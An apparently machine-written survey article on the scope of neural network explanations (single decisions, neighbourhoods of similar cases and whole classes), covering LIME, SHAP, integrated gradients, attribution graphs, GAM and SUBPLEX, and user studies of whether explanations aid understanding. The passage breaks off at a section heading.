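# Explaining one decision, similar decisions or a whole class: the scope of neural network explanations and whether they help people understand

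## One decision, similar decisions, or a whole class

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Lenders, hospitals and websites use neural networks as classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as "likely to repay" and "likely to default", or "malignant" and "benign". A network stores what it has learned in a very large set of numerical parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from them. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for giving people such reasons.

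An explanation of a neural network can cover one decision, a set of similar decisions, or everything the network assigns to a class. According to Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, the right scope depends on the reader, since a patient or bank client wants to know about one case, while someone checking a model for bias gets more from an account of the whole model. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether explanations help such readers understand the model better.

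### What a network computes

A lender might use a neural network to score loan applications. Its input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), one for each feature of the application, such as income or the number of late payments. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the results. The network's output is a score f(x), the estimated probability that the applicant will default, and the lender refuses the loan if f(x) exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the outcomes of past loans.

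An instance is one input together with the model's output for it, here one application and its score. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers (activations) that a hidden layer produces for an input are the input's representation. Distances between representations can be used to find cases that the network processes alike, even where the raw data look different. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a form of explanation that shows the user the cases whose hidden-layer activations are closest to those of the case at hand.

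*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) treats networks with ReLU layers as piecewise linear functions, which divide the space of possible inputs into regions. Within one region, the output (before any final conversion into a probability) is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A short list of weights therefore describes the network exactly for one applicant and for everyone else in the same region. The weights can be different in other regions, which is why the scope of an explanation matters.

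Many explanations of single decisions are attributions, which score each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. In Camburu's example, a model gives four stars to the review "The movie was very good", and an attribution might credit "good" with 3 of them and "very" with 1. A contribution only makes sense relative to some alternative, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call the baseline. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, they define an attribution for an input x relative to a baseline input x′ as a vector (a₁, …, a_n), in which a_i is the contribution of x_i to the output. For a photograph, the baseline might be an all-black image.

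Two methods can divide credit between features differently even when they use the same baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, credits the whole rise to the first feature. The Shapley method, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could change from baseline to input, credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

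### Three questions about one refusal

*Context Sight*, by Yuan and Bertini, discusses a debugging tool using the example of a loan applicant whose "percentage of trades with balance" (roughly, the share of credit accounts on which money is owed) is 80. A network wrongly predicts that this applicant will default.

One can ask why the model refused this applicant. One can also ask how it treats applicants like this one, or what makes it refuse applicants at all. The answers may have little in common, as a small example adapted from Amoukou and Brunel makes plain. Let the model be

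f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ if x₅ ≤ 0, and f(x) = a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ if x₅ > 0.

Say that x₁ is the share of accounts with a balance, x₂ the number of late payments, x₃ savings and x₄ years in the current job, while x₅ is positive for people who already have a mortgage. For an applicant without a mortgage, only balances and late payments affect the score. The same is true of similar applicants without mortgages, so examining them would confirm that the two-feature rule extends beyond one case. An explanation of refusals in general must include all five features. All three explanations are correct, but a reader who applies the explanation for one applicant to the whole model will wrongly expect late payments to count against a mortgage holder.

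Amoukou and Brunel use their version of the example to show that Shapley values for this single prediction generally give savings and job tenure a non-zero score, although neither played any part in it. The calculation averages over inputs in which x₅ has the opposite sign, so it includes the half of the model that applies to other people. An explanation of one decision can therefore also reflect how the model behaves on other inputs.

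### From one point to the whole input space

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give definitions that put the different scopes on one scale. An explanation, for them, is a surrogate model T: a simple model, such as a short list of rules or a linear formula, that imitates the network f. Let L(T, f, A) measure how badly T imitates f on a region A of the input space, and let Ω(T) measure how complex T is. Then T explains f on A if

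L(T, f, A) ≤ inf L(T′, f, A) + ε and Ω(T) ≤ κ,

where the infimum runs over all candidate models T′. In words, T comes within a tolerance ε of the best available imitation, and it is simple enough to read. The first condition is a relative one. If every candidate imitates the network badly on A, the least bad of them still passes, so a careful reader will want to see the error itself.

Scope enters only through the choice of A. For a local explanation of an instance x, the region is the ball of radius r around it,

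B(x, r) = {z : d(x, z) ≤ r},

where d is a measure of distance between inputs. For a global explanation, A is the whole relevant region, for example all the inputs on which people intend to use the model. As r grows, the ball takes in more and more applicants until it covers that region too. The neighbourhood lies between the two ends, and no value of r marks the place where local stops and global starts.

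Since even the formal local explanation covers a ball, it helps to distinguish explanations further by what the reader receives. A single-decision explanation gives the reason for the model's output on one instance, and the cases around that instance serve only to help find the reason. A neighbourhood explanation describes how the model treats the instance together with the cases most similar to it.

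A class-level explanation describes what leads the model to assign inputs to a given class. It is the part of a global explanation that concerns that class. To explain refusals, the region A must include applicants whom the model accepts as well as those it refuses, because a surrogate that always outputs "refuse" would match the model perfectly on the refused applicants without explaining anything.

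*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) also works between the single decision and the whole class, but uses real cases instead of a ball. The procedure starts with the whole data set and keeps only the people who resemble the target person on one feature, then those who also resemble the target on a second feature, and so on, until perhaps only the target remains. Each group along the way is a cohort, and the value of the features that define it is the cohort's average output minus the overall average. If the average predicted risk of default were 10 per cent for all applicants and 35 per cent for those with a number of late payments similar to the target's, late payments taken alone would have a value of 25 percentage points.

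Authors have not agreed on a name for this middle ground. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) uses "global" for explanations of subpopulations, whose number the user can adjust. Amoukou and Brunel prefer "regional". According to *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020), an explanation for a subgroup of patients can count as global or local, depending on how one looks at the subgroup. A method's label is therefore a poor guide to its scope, so readers have to check which cases the explanation covers.

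### The context of an instance

Yuan and Bertini call the other cases the context of an instance, which they define as a set of cases selected or generated by some criterion to understand how the model arrived at its output for that instance. For the refused applicant, the context could be the twenty most similar past applicants, or a few counterfactuals, which are copies of the application altered so that the model would accept them.

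"Context" has two other meanings in this literature. In image recognition it usually refers to an object's surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, discuss a photograph of a butterfly in which the leaf also contributes to the network's answer. In work on language models it refers to text that the model receives, and *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) defines it as the instructions or prompts. Both kinds of context are part of the single input that the model is processing, whereas Yuan and Bertini use the word for other inputs.

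An explanation of one decision can depend on a very large context. American law requires lenders to give a refused applicant the "principal reasons" for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two example methods from the official commentary on the rule. Both pick out the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The notice concerns one person either way, but changing the context can change the reasons given. An attribution's baseline is also a context by this definition, with a single case in it.

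### Faithfulness and understanding

An explanation may suit its reader but misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that evaluators rely on proxies for faithfulness because they cannot observe a model's reasoning directly. These proxies can conflict, and Shanklin and colleagues compare several. A sufficiency test keeps only the features the explanation names and checks whether the model's score stays about the same. A comprehensiveness test removes those features and checks whether the score drops.

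A model might refuse anyone with a low income and also anyone with many late payments. If an applicant has both problems, an explanation that names only the late payments is sufficient, because they alone would have led to a refusal. It is not comprehensive, because the applicant would still be refused for low income without them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for accuracy leaves open what exactly an explanation should be taken to mean, and that this has to depend on how the explanation is used. An applicant who plans to clear the late payments and apply again has good reason to want a comprehensive explanation.

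Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, and researchers can test it without human readers. Simulatability depends on what a person can work out about the model. Lipton calls a model simulatable in the strict sense if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time, which rules out any large network. Experimenters use the term more loosely to mean how well a person can predict the model's output on an input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) connects faithfulness and simulatability with the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs.

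Researchers have taken "understanding" to mean several things besides prediction. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 studies with human participants and found a range of tasks. The term "counterfactual simulation" refers to two different tasks. Rong and colleagues use it for a task in which participants change an input to reach a chosen output, while in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) participants predict the output after someone else has changed the input. The table lists these as separate measures and applies each to the loan model.

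| Measure | What the participant does |
|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Reads a new application and predicts the model's decision |
| Counterfactual simulation | Sees an application, the decision and an explanation, then predicts the decision for an altered version |
| Changing the output | Edits a refused application until the model would accept it |
| Feature questions | States which features the model uses, or whether more late payments raise the score |
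| Spotting errors | Identifies applications, or kinds of application, on which the model is wrong |
| Deciding better | Makes the loan decision with the model's help, and the experimenter counts correct decisions |
| Felt understanding | Rates agreement with a statement about understanding the model |

The data in the last row are the easiest to collect. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), for instance, participants rated the statement "I can predict how the model will behave" and also took a six-question quiz that tested their understanding. Rong and colleagues warn that felt and actual understanding often differ.

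The more objective measures have weaknesses too. Participants may recognise the right option in a multiple-choice test without being able to produce it, or they may guess, a risk that *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) raises. Someone who knows about lending may also do well on a prediction task through common sense, without learning anything about the model. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) therefore scores prediction accuracy, knowledge of the model and recognition of its weak spots separately. Studies that report on "understanding" can measure quite different things, and success on one measure does not guarantee success on another. Shymanski (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cites an argument that neither people's ratings nor their grasp of a model predicts well how a human and an AI will perform as a team.

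### Four positions

Advocates of single-decision explanations hold that a person facing a decision needs the reasons for it, and that a simple surrogate model can imitate a network closely around one input but not everywhere. Others would show the decision alongside similar ones, because a reader who sees a single case cannot tell whether the model applies the same pattern to the next. Those who prefer to explain the class or the whole model want to know what the model does in general. They can cite Bracamonte, Hidano and colleagues (2022), whose *Feature-level Approach for the Evaluation of Text Classification Models* discusses how hard it is to judge from one case whether a fault is widespread. Sceptics, including Lipton, warn that explanations produced after the fact can be plausible but misleading, and may make people more confident in a model without helping them understand it.

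## The case for explaining a single decision

Nobody can give a short and accurate description of everything a large neural network does. But its behaviour near one input may be simple, much as a few metres of a winding road are almost straight. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) consider it far more feasible to imitate a model near one instance than everywhere. They accept that the result may not apply elsewhere, since a feature can matter in one case and hardly at all in the model as a whole. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), researchers had until then called a model interpretable if they could briefly summarise all of its behaviour, whereas the new methods summarised its behaviour for a single prediction.

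The other argument is that the person who wants an explanation may need to judge only one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can use medical knowledge to judge these reasons and decide whether to accept the prediction, regardless of how the model treats other patients.

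Developers can also learn from one case. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier (a support vector machine, not a neural network) to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It correctly classified 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. But an explanation of its prediction for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the important words, though they have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. One explanation was enough to reveal this fault, but measuring its effect took a further test on web pages about the two subjects, where the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent.

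### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), works with any classifier because it needs only the model's outputs.

Suppose a network gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. LIME represents the review as a string of ones, one for each distinct word. It makes altered copies by switching some ones to zeros, which deletes those words. (For a photograph, the units are patches of similar pixels, and a zero turns a patch grey.) The network then scores every copy, and LIME weights the copies by their closeness to the original:

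π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and the kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls, and so how much context the explanation takes in. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the network's scores for the weighted copies, with non-zero coefficients for at most K words. If the score stays near 0.9 in copies that keep the word "superb" and drops to about 0.4 in copies without it, "superb" gets a coefficient of about 0.5.

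In symbols, the explanation of x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ], with L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the network, G is the set of candidate linear models, z is an altered copy and z′ is its string of ones and zeros. The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Like the general definition by Fossemò and colleagues, the objective combines imitation error with complexity, but it uses weights that decrease with distance instead of a ball with a sharp edge. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so LIME selects the words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then estimates their coefficients by least squares.

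Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME picks the right features by applying it to logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any instance. On average, it recovered more than 90 per cent of the features these models used. Nobody can run the same check on a large network, because the features it truly uses are unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that LIME cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of image patches can express the reason. If the network is highly non-linear even near the instance, no linear model will be faithful, although users can measure the error on the altered copies of the instance.

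### Shapley attributions

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In one example, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. To explain the score of a patient with both symptoms, they start from a patient with neither, add the symptoms one at a time and record how the score changes.

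| Order | Change due to fever | Change due to cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | +5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | +5 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the score of 2. For a set F of M features, the value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

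Most networks cannot process an input with a feature missing, so SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S. The result therefore depends on the population used to compute that expectation. The number of combinations is also a problem, because 20 features have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression like LIME's yields Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights in place of LIME's. These weights are largest for copies of the input that keep almost all or almost none of its features, whereas LIME gives the most weight to copies close to the original.

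They also asked crowd workers to divide the credit in two small problems, one of which was the sickness score. The most common answers, from 30 people in one problem and 52 in the other, were much closer to SHAP's than to those of LIME or a third method, DeepLIFT. This suggests that Shapley values match many people's sense of a fair division. But the workers already knew the rule behind each output, so the experiment could not show whether SHAP helps anyone understand a network whose rule they do not know.

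### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a network's output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. It looks like a natural measure of importance, but Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature network for which it fails:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attribution would give the feature no credit, even though it alone produced the output.

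Integrated gradients avoids this by accumulating gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the baseline to the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in output. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

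Summing the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line is usually accurate to within 5 per cent. This takes much less computation than finding Shapley values for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 features to put in order. Unlike LIME, integrated gradients requires access to the network's gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has a score near zero.

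They used the method to debug networks. One network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms of one molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. By investigating this one explanation, the researchers found a flaw in the whole network, whose architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms.

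### The husky and wolf experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations lead people to notice a fault of this kind. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression that took its inputs from an early layer of Inception, an image network from Google. It learned to label a picture "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

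The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

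| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment is good evidence that explanations can draw trained people's attention to a simple, visible fault. It did not test whether the students could predict the classifier's answers on new photographs. No comparison group took a second look without explanations, and 12 students had already suspected that the classifier was relying on snow. The students judged only a faulty classifier, so they could have lost trust partly because the explanations made them more suspicious in general. The questions were also about the classifier as a whole, so the students had to generalise from ten explanations. Later user studies used stricter designs.

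### Attribution graphs for language models

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients score the parts of an input but do not describe the steps between input and output. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method that traces some of those steps in language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model.

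A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a replacement model whose units more often stand for one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They call these units features, but they are internal to the model, unlike the input features that LIME scores. An attribution graph has nodes for the internal features active on a prompt, for the prompt's tokens and for possible output tokens. The edge from node s to node t has the strength

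A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w_(s→t) is the weight of the connection on that prompt. The edges into an internal feature add up to its total input. Because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, software removes the less influential parts, typically cutting the number of nodes to a tenth at the cost of 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group related features by hand.

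Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the graph against the real model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

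An attribution graph covers one prompt because its error terms and attention patterns are specific to that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues add the error terms because the replacement model is imperfect, and these terms make its activations match the original model's exactly on the prompt. They also hold fixed the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. They compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away. An attribution graph resembles LIME's linear model in this respect, although it describes internal steps as well as inputs.

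Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and cannot guarantee that it operates in others. They obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. They can sometimes recognise a general mechanism by finding the same features and connections in several graphs. This gives only a lower bound on how general the mechanism is, because different features may do the same job on different prompts. For instance, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve.

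Software released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) soon let other researchers make such graphs for models with downloadable weights. Two months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an account of the attention patterns. Work in 2026 has reduced the manual labour. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the description of graphs from start to finish. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to group the features. On questions like the one about Dallas, the model recovered the intermediate step for 97 of 100 prompts. Patel, Zhang and Hu then annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and used a language model to select those worth a person's time.

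*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that also processes images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends them to an image generator. Each graph in the image generator accounts for one internal feature at one position and one generation step, rather than a whole picture.

Several studies examine what carries over from one prompt to the next. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools results across phrasings of the same fact and discards features whose effect changes direction between them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces how models represent concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts per concept. Its graphs differed at the edges, but the features most predictive of a concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

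Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied a related kind of explanation, the circuit, which is the small part of a model that matters most for an answer. They extracted one circuit per example, for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks. When they built circuits from large components, a median of 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the examples. For individual neurons, the figure was 3.9 per cent. The circuits built from large components recurred partly because they were not specific to a task. Disabling another task's circuit did about as much harm as disabling the task's own. An explanation of one answer may therefore apply to others only when it is too coarse to reveal much about the task.

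Two explanations can also look different when the model is doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five small language models, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure but were largely interchangeable. Prompts can nevertheless fall into natural groups. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces a method that extracts a circuit from a single run of the model, without a replacement model. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, for a task about who received an object, these circuits cluster into recurring families of prompts.

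### Different answers about the same decision

One objection to all these methods is that the explanation of a decision depends on who computes it and how. In the earlier example of the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients credits only x₁ because x₁ is smaller all along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Shapley values split the credit between the two features because the output rises only after both have been added, in either order. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's values can differ markedly from SHAP's for the same input. Two runs of LIME can also differ because it draws its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's fitting.

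Explanation methods also give different results for language models. Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same examples, and the methods' scores correlated only weakly (0.36 on average). The component circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks (0.56).

The baseline matters even when the model is fully transparent. Suppose each late payment adds 5 percentage points to an applicant's predicted risk of default, and the applicant has three. Those three late payments contribute +10 points if the baseline is someone with one late payment, and −5 if it is someone with four. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give these figures.

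Sundararajan and colleagues defend baselines convincingly by pointing out that people who blame something on a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The two figures for late payments are both right because they are based on different comparisons. This defence works only if the explanation states the comparison, since an applicant who sees only "+10" will draw the opposite conclusion about late payments from one who sees only "−5".

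Disagreement between methods is harder to answer because experiments do not easily settle it. When researchers delete the pixels with the highest scores and the output drops, the network may only be reacting to an image unlike those it was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore judge methods by axioms. One axiom requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output on every input, and DeepLIFT violates it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that a set of axioms can be strict enough that only one method satisfies them.

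Unfortunately, different axioms single out different methods. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the scores add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes to rely on it as much as before or more. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features alike. Their axioms also allow Shapley values, which average over several paths.

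The axioms rule out some bad methods, but they don't settle the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), someone who wants to raise the output should increase x₁, the feature that integrated gradients credits. If they want to know what the output depended on, they may prefer the Shapley answer, which credits both features, because the output would have been zero if either feature had been zero.

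## The case for explaining a decision through similar ones

The LIME explanation showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", but it could not show how many other posts had the same problem. Advocates of explaining a decision together with similar ones want readers to see for themselves how far such a pattern extends.

Advocates of explaining a decision through similar ones also distrust averages over a whole class. Suppose a network refuses some applicants for late payments and others for high balances. An average over all refusals would give both features moderate importance, which is wrong for both groups. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) treats subpopulations as a middle level between a global view that is too coarse and the very detailed view of a single instance.

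People also ask for comparable cases. *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which doctors wanted to check a diagnosis tool against similar patients from its training data, and non-experts asked for concrete examples. A reader can compare an applicant with three earlier applicants without knowing what an attribution is.

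Some tools show the reader the cases nearest to the one being explained. Others explain every decision separately, then group the decisions with similar explanations.

### Single cases and subsets at Facebook

Engineers were already combining single cases with groups of cases before researchers built tools for it. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) designed their tool, *ACTIVIS*, in sessions with over 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. Many of them kept a collection of test cases whose correct labels they knew, and followed one case at a time through a network. This worked well for a short text, which anyone can read, but badly for an article that the network received as a long list of numbers, such as its length and popularity. Some preferred to ask how the model treated all articles on one topic or from one period. Going through cases one by one was also tedious,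 and the company's training sets could have billions of rows.

ActiVis shows single instances and subsets of instances in the same table. Each column is a neuron in a layer the user selects. Each row shows either the activations for one instance or the average activations for a subset. The user can quickly see whether a misclassified instance activates the same neurons as its true class.

Kahng and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary user, Susan, whose network sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. It misclassifies several questions that call for a number as requests for a description. Susan notices that many of them begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", so she groups all the questions that begin this way. The network's average activations for this group form no clear pattern, and she concludes that it may not have learned to tell different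 kinds of "What is" question apart.

Susan needed the single errors to form her hypothesis and the subset to check it. But the row for her subset is an average, so it would also look blurred if the network had two distinct and consistent ways of handling "What is" questions. A user-defined subset can hide smaller groups just as a class average can, which is a reason to define the groups by the model's behaviour instead.

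### Grouping decisions by their explanations

Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, worked with medical and machine learning experts at a New York hospital. Their classifier used patients' medications to predict whether the hospital would admit them. They had earlier tried grouping cases by the classifier's score, but found that the groups mostly reflected the structure of the data rather than how the classifier made its decisions.

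So they looked for the smallest change to each patient's record that would reverse the prediction, such as removing two particular drugs. They grouped patients whose explanations named the same drugs, and the tool reported how often the classifier was right about each group. An analyst might then find, for example, that the classifier was reliable when its prediction depended on a patient's antibiotics, but not when it depended on an anti-nausea drug.

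This method only groups explanations that name exactly the same features. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, which introduced the method GAM (global attribution mapping), also groups explanations that are merely similar. GAM starts with an attribution for every case, from LIME, integrated gradients or another method. It then converts each attribution a into shares that add up to 1:

s_i = |a_i| / Σ_j |a_j|.

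Taking absolute values discards the direction of each feature's effect. If late payments raise one applicant's risk score and a clean record lowers another's by the same amount, GAM represents the two identically. A group can therefore contain both accepted and refused applicants, and its explanation shows which features mattered but not whether they raised or lowered the score.

Next, GAM ranks the features of each case by their shares and measures how far apart two rankings are. For two cases with shares s and t, one of its distances is

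d(s, t) = Σ over pairs i < j of w_i w_j × [1 if s and t rank i and j in opposite orders, otherwise 0], with w_i = s_i t_i.

Suppose one applicant's shares are 0.5 for late payments, 0.3 for balances and 0.2 for savings, and another's are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Only late payments and balances change places in the ranking. Each one's weight is the product of its two shares, 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the distance is the product of the two weights, 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. If two applicants rank every feature in the same order, their distance is zero, however much the shares differ. GAM can also use another distance, based on the squared differences between ranks, which is faster to compute when there are many features.

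The formula detects whether the order of two features has changed, but because it multiplies the weights, it is a poor guide to how different two explanations are. Cases with shares of (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95) depend on different features, yet their distance is only 0.003, while the distance between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), which are nearly the same, is 0.062.

GAM then sorts the cases into K groups with an algorithm called K-medoids, which picks K cases at random as centres and assigns every other case to the nearest centre. It then replaces each centre with the group member that has the smallest total distance to the others, and repeats the assignment and replacement until the groups stop changing. The final centres, called medoids, are real cases. GAM presents each medoid's shares as the explanation of its group and reports the group's size. Users can increase K to see smaller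 groups, or choose the K that best separates the groups by a standard score.

*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* reports a test on artificial data with two features, A and B. Only A distinguished the two classes in half of the cases, and only B did in the other half. Using LIME attributions for 2,000 cases, GAM found a group of 953 in which A had a 0.93 share of the importance and a group of 1,047 in which B had a 0.95 share. Averaging the two explanations would have made A and B look about equally important, although only one of them was useful in each case. In a second version of the data, A was the useful feature in 75 per cent of cases, and GAM put 72 per cent of cases in the corresponding group.

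The result was less stable with other attribution methods. With integrated gradients, the group sizes varied greatly with the baseline. Even a baseline chosen to give a neutral prediction produced groups of 610 and 1,390, which match neither version of the data. GAM's groups thus depend on the attribution method used, and the share of cases in each group is less precise than it looks.

A network may reason in much the same way across several groups. When GAM used DeepLIFT attributions to divide 1,000 mushrooms into three groups, the groups shared on average 8 of their 10 most important features. On a small data set of iris flowers, the three groups matched the three predicted species except for one flower, so explaining the groups was almost the same as explaining the classes.

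GAM's two user studies provide little evidence that GAM helps people understand a network better. In one, 55 online workers saw a bar chart of GAM's explanation for a credit model. The model had ten features, all shown without names, of which seven were useful and three were random noise. When the workers were asked to remove the three least important features, they picked the noise features in 94 per cent of cases. This shows that people can read the chart and that GAM gave the noise little weight. In the other study, 55 credit modellers compared GAM with SP-LIME, which selects a small, varied set of LIME explanations to represent the model. They split almost evenly between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference.

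SUBPLEX makes this kind of grouping interactive. It compresses the attributions into fewer dimensions, so that many near-zero values do not distort the distances, and then clusters them. The user sees a map on which nearby points have similar attributions, beside bar charts of each group's average attributions. The user can split or merge groups by selecting points.

Chan and colleagues describe how an expert in credit scoring used this approach on a neural network trained on 6,600 loan applications. The important features were recent credit inquiries and overdue accounts for one group of applicants, and the age of their accounts for another. The expert removed another group, which had no strong attributions, before interpreting the rest. This made the map clearer, but it also excluded the applicants whose decisions the attributions failed to explain.

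The expert then added meaningless random features to the data, retrained the network and looked at the groups again. The random features had little effect on decisions in the groups where the reasons were clear. They mattered more in the groups without clear reasons, which Chan and colleagues attribute to how few such applicants there were in training. An average could hide this fault because most applicants were unaffected. However, this was a demonstration by one expert and did not test whether SUBPLEX would help other people find the fault faster.

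### Experiments with the nearest cases

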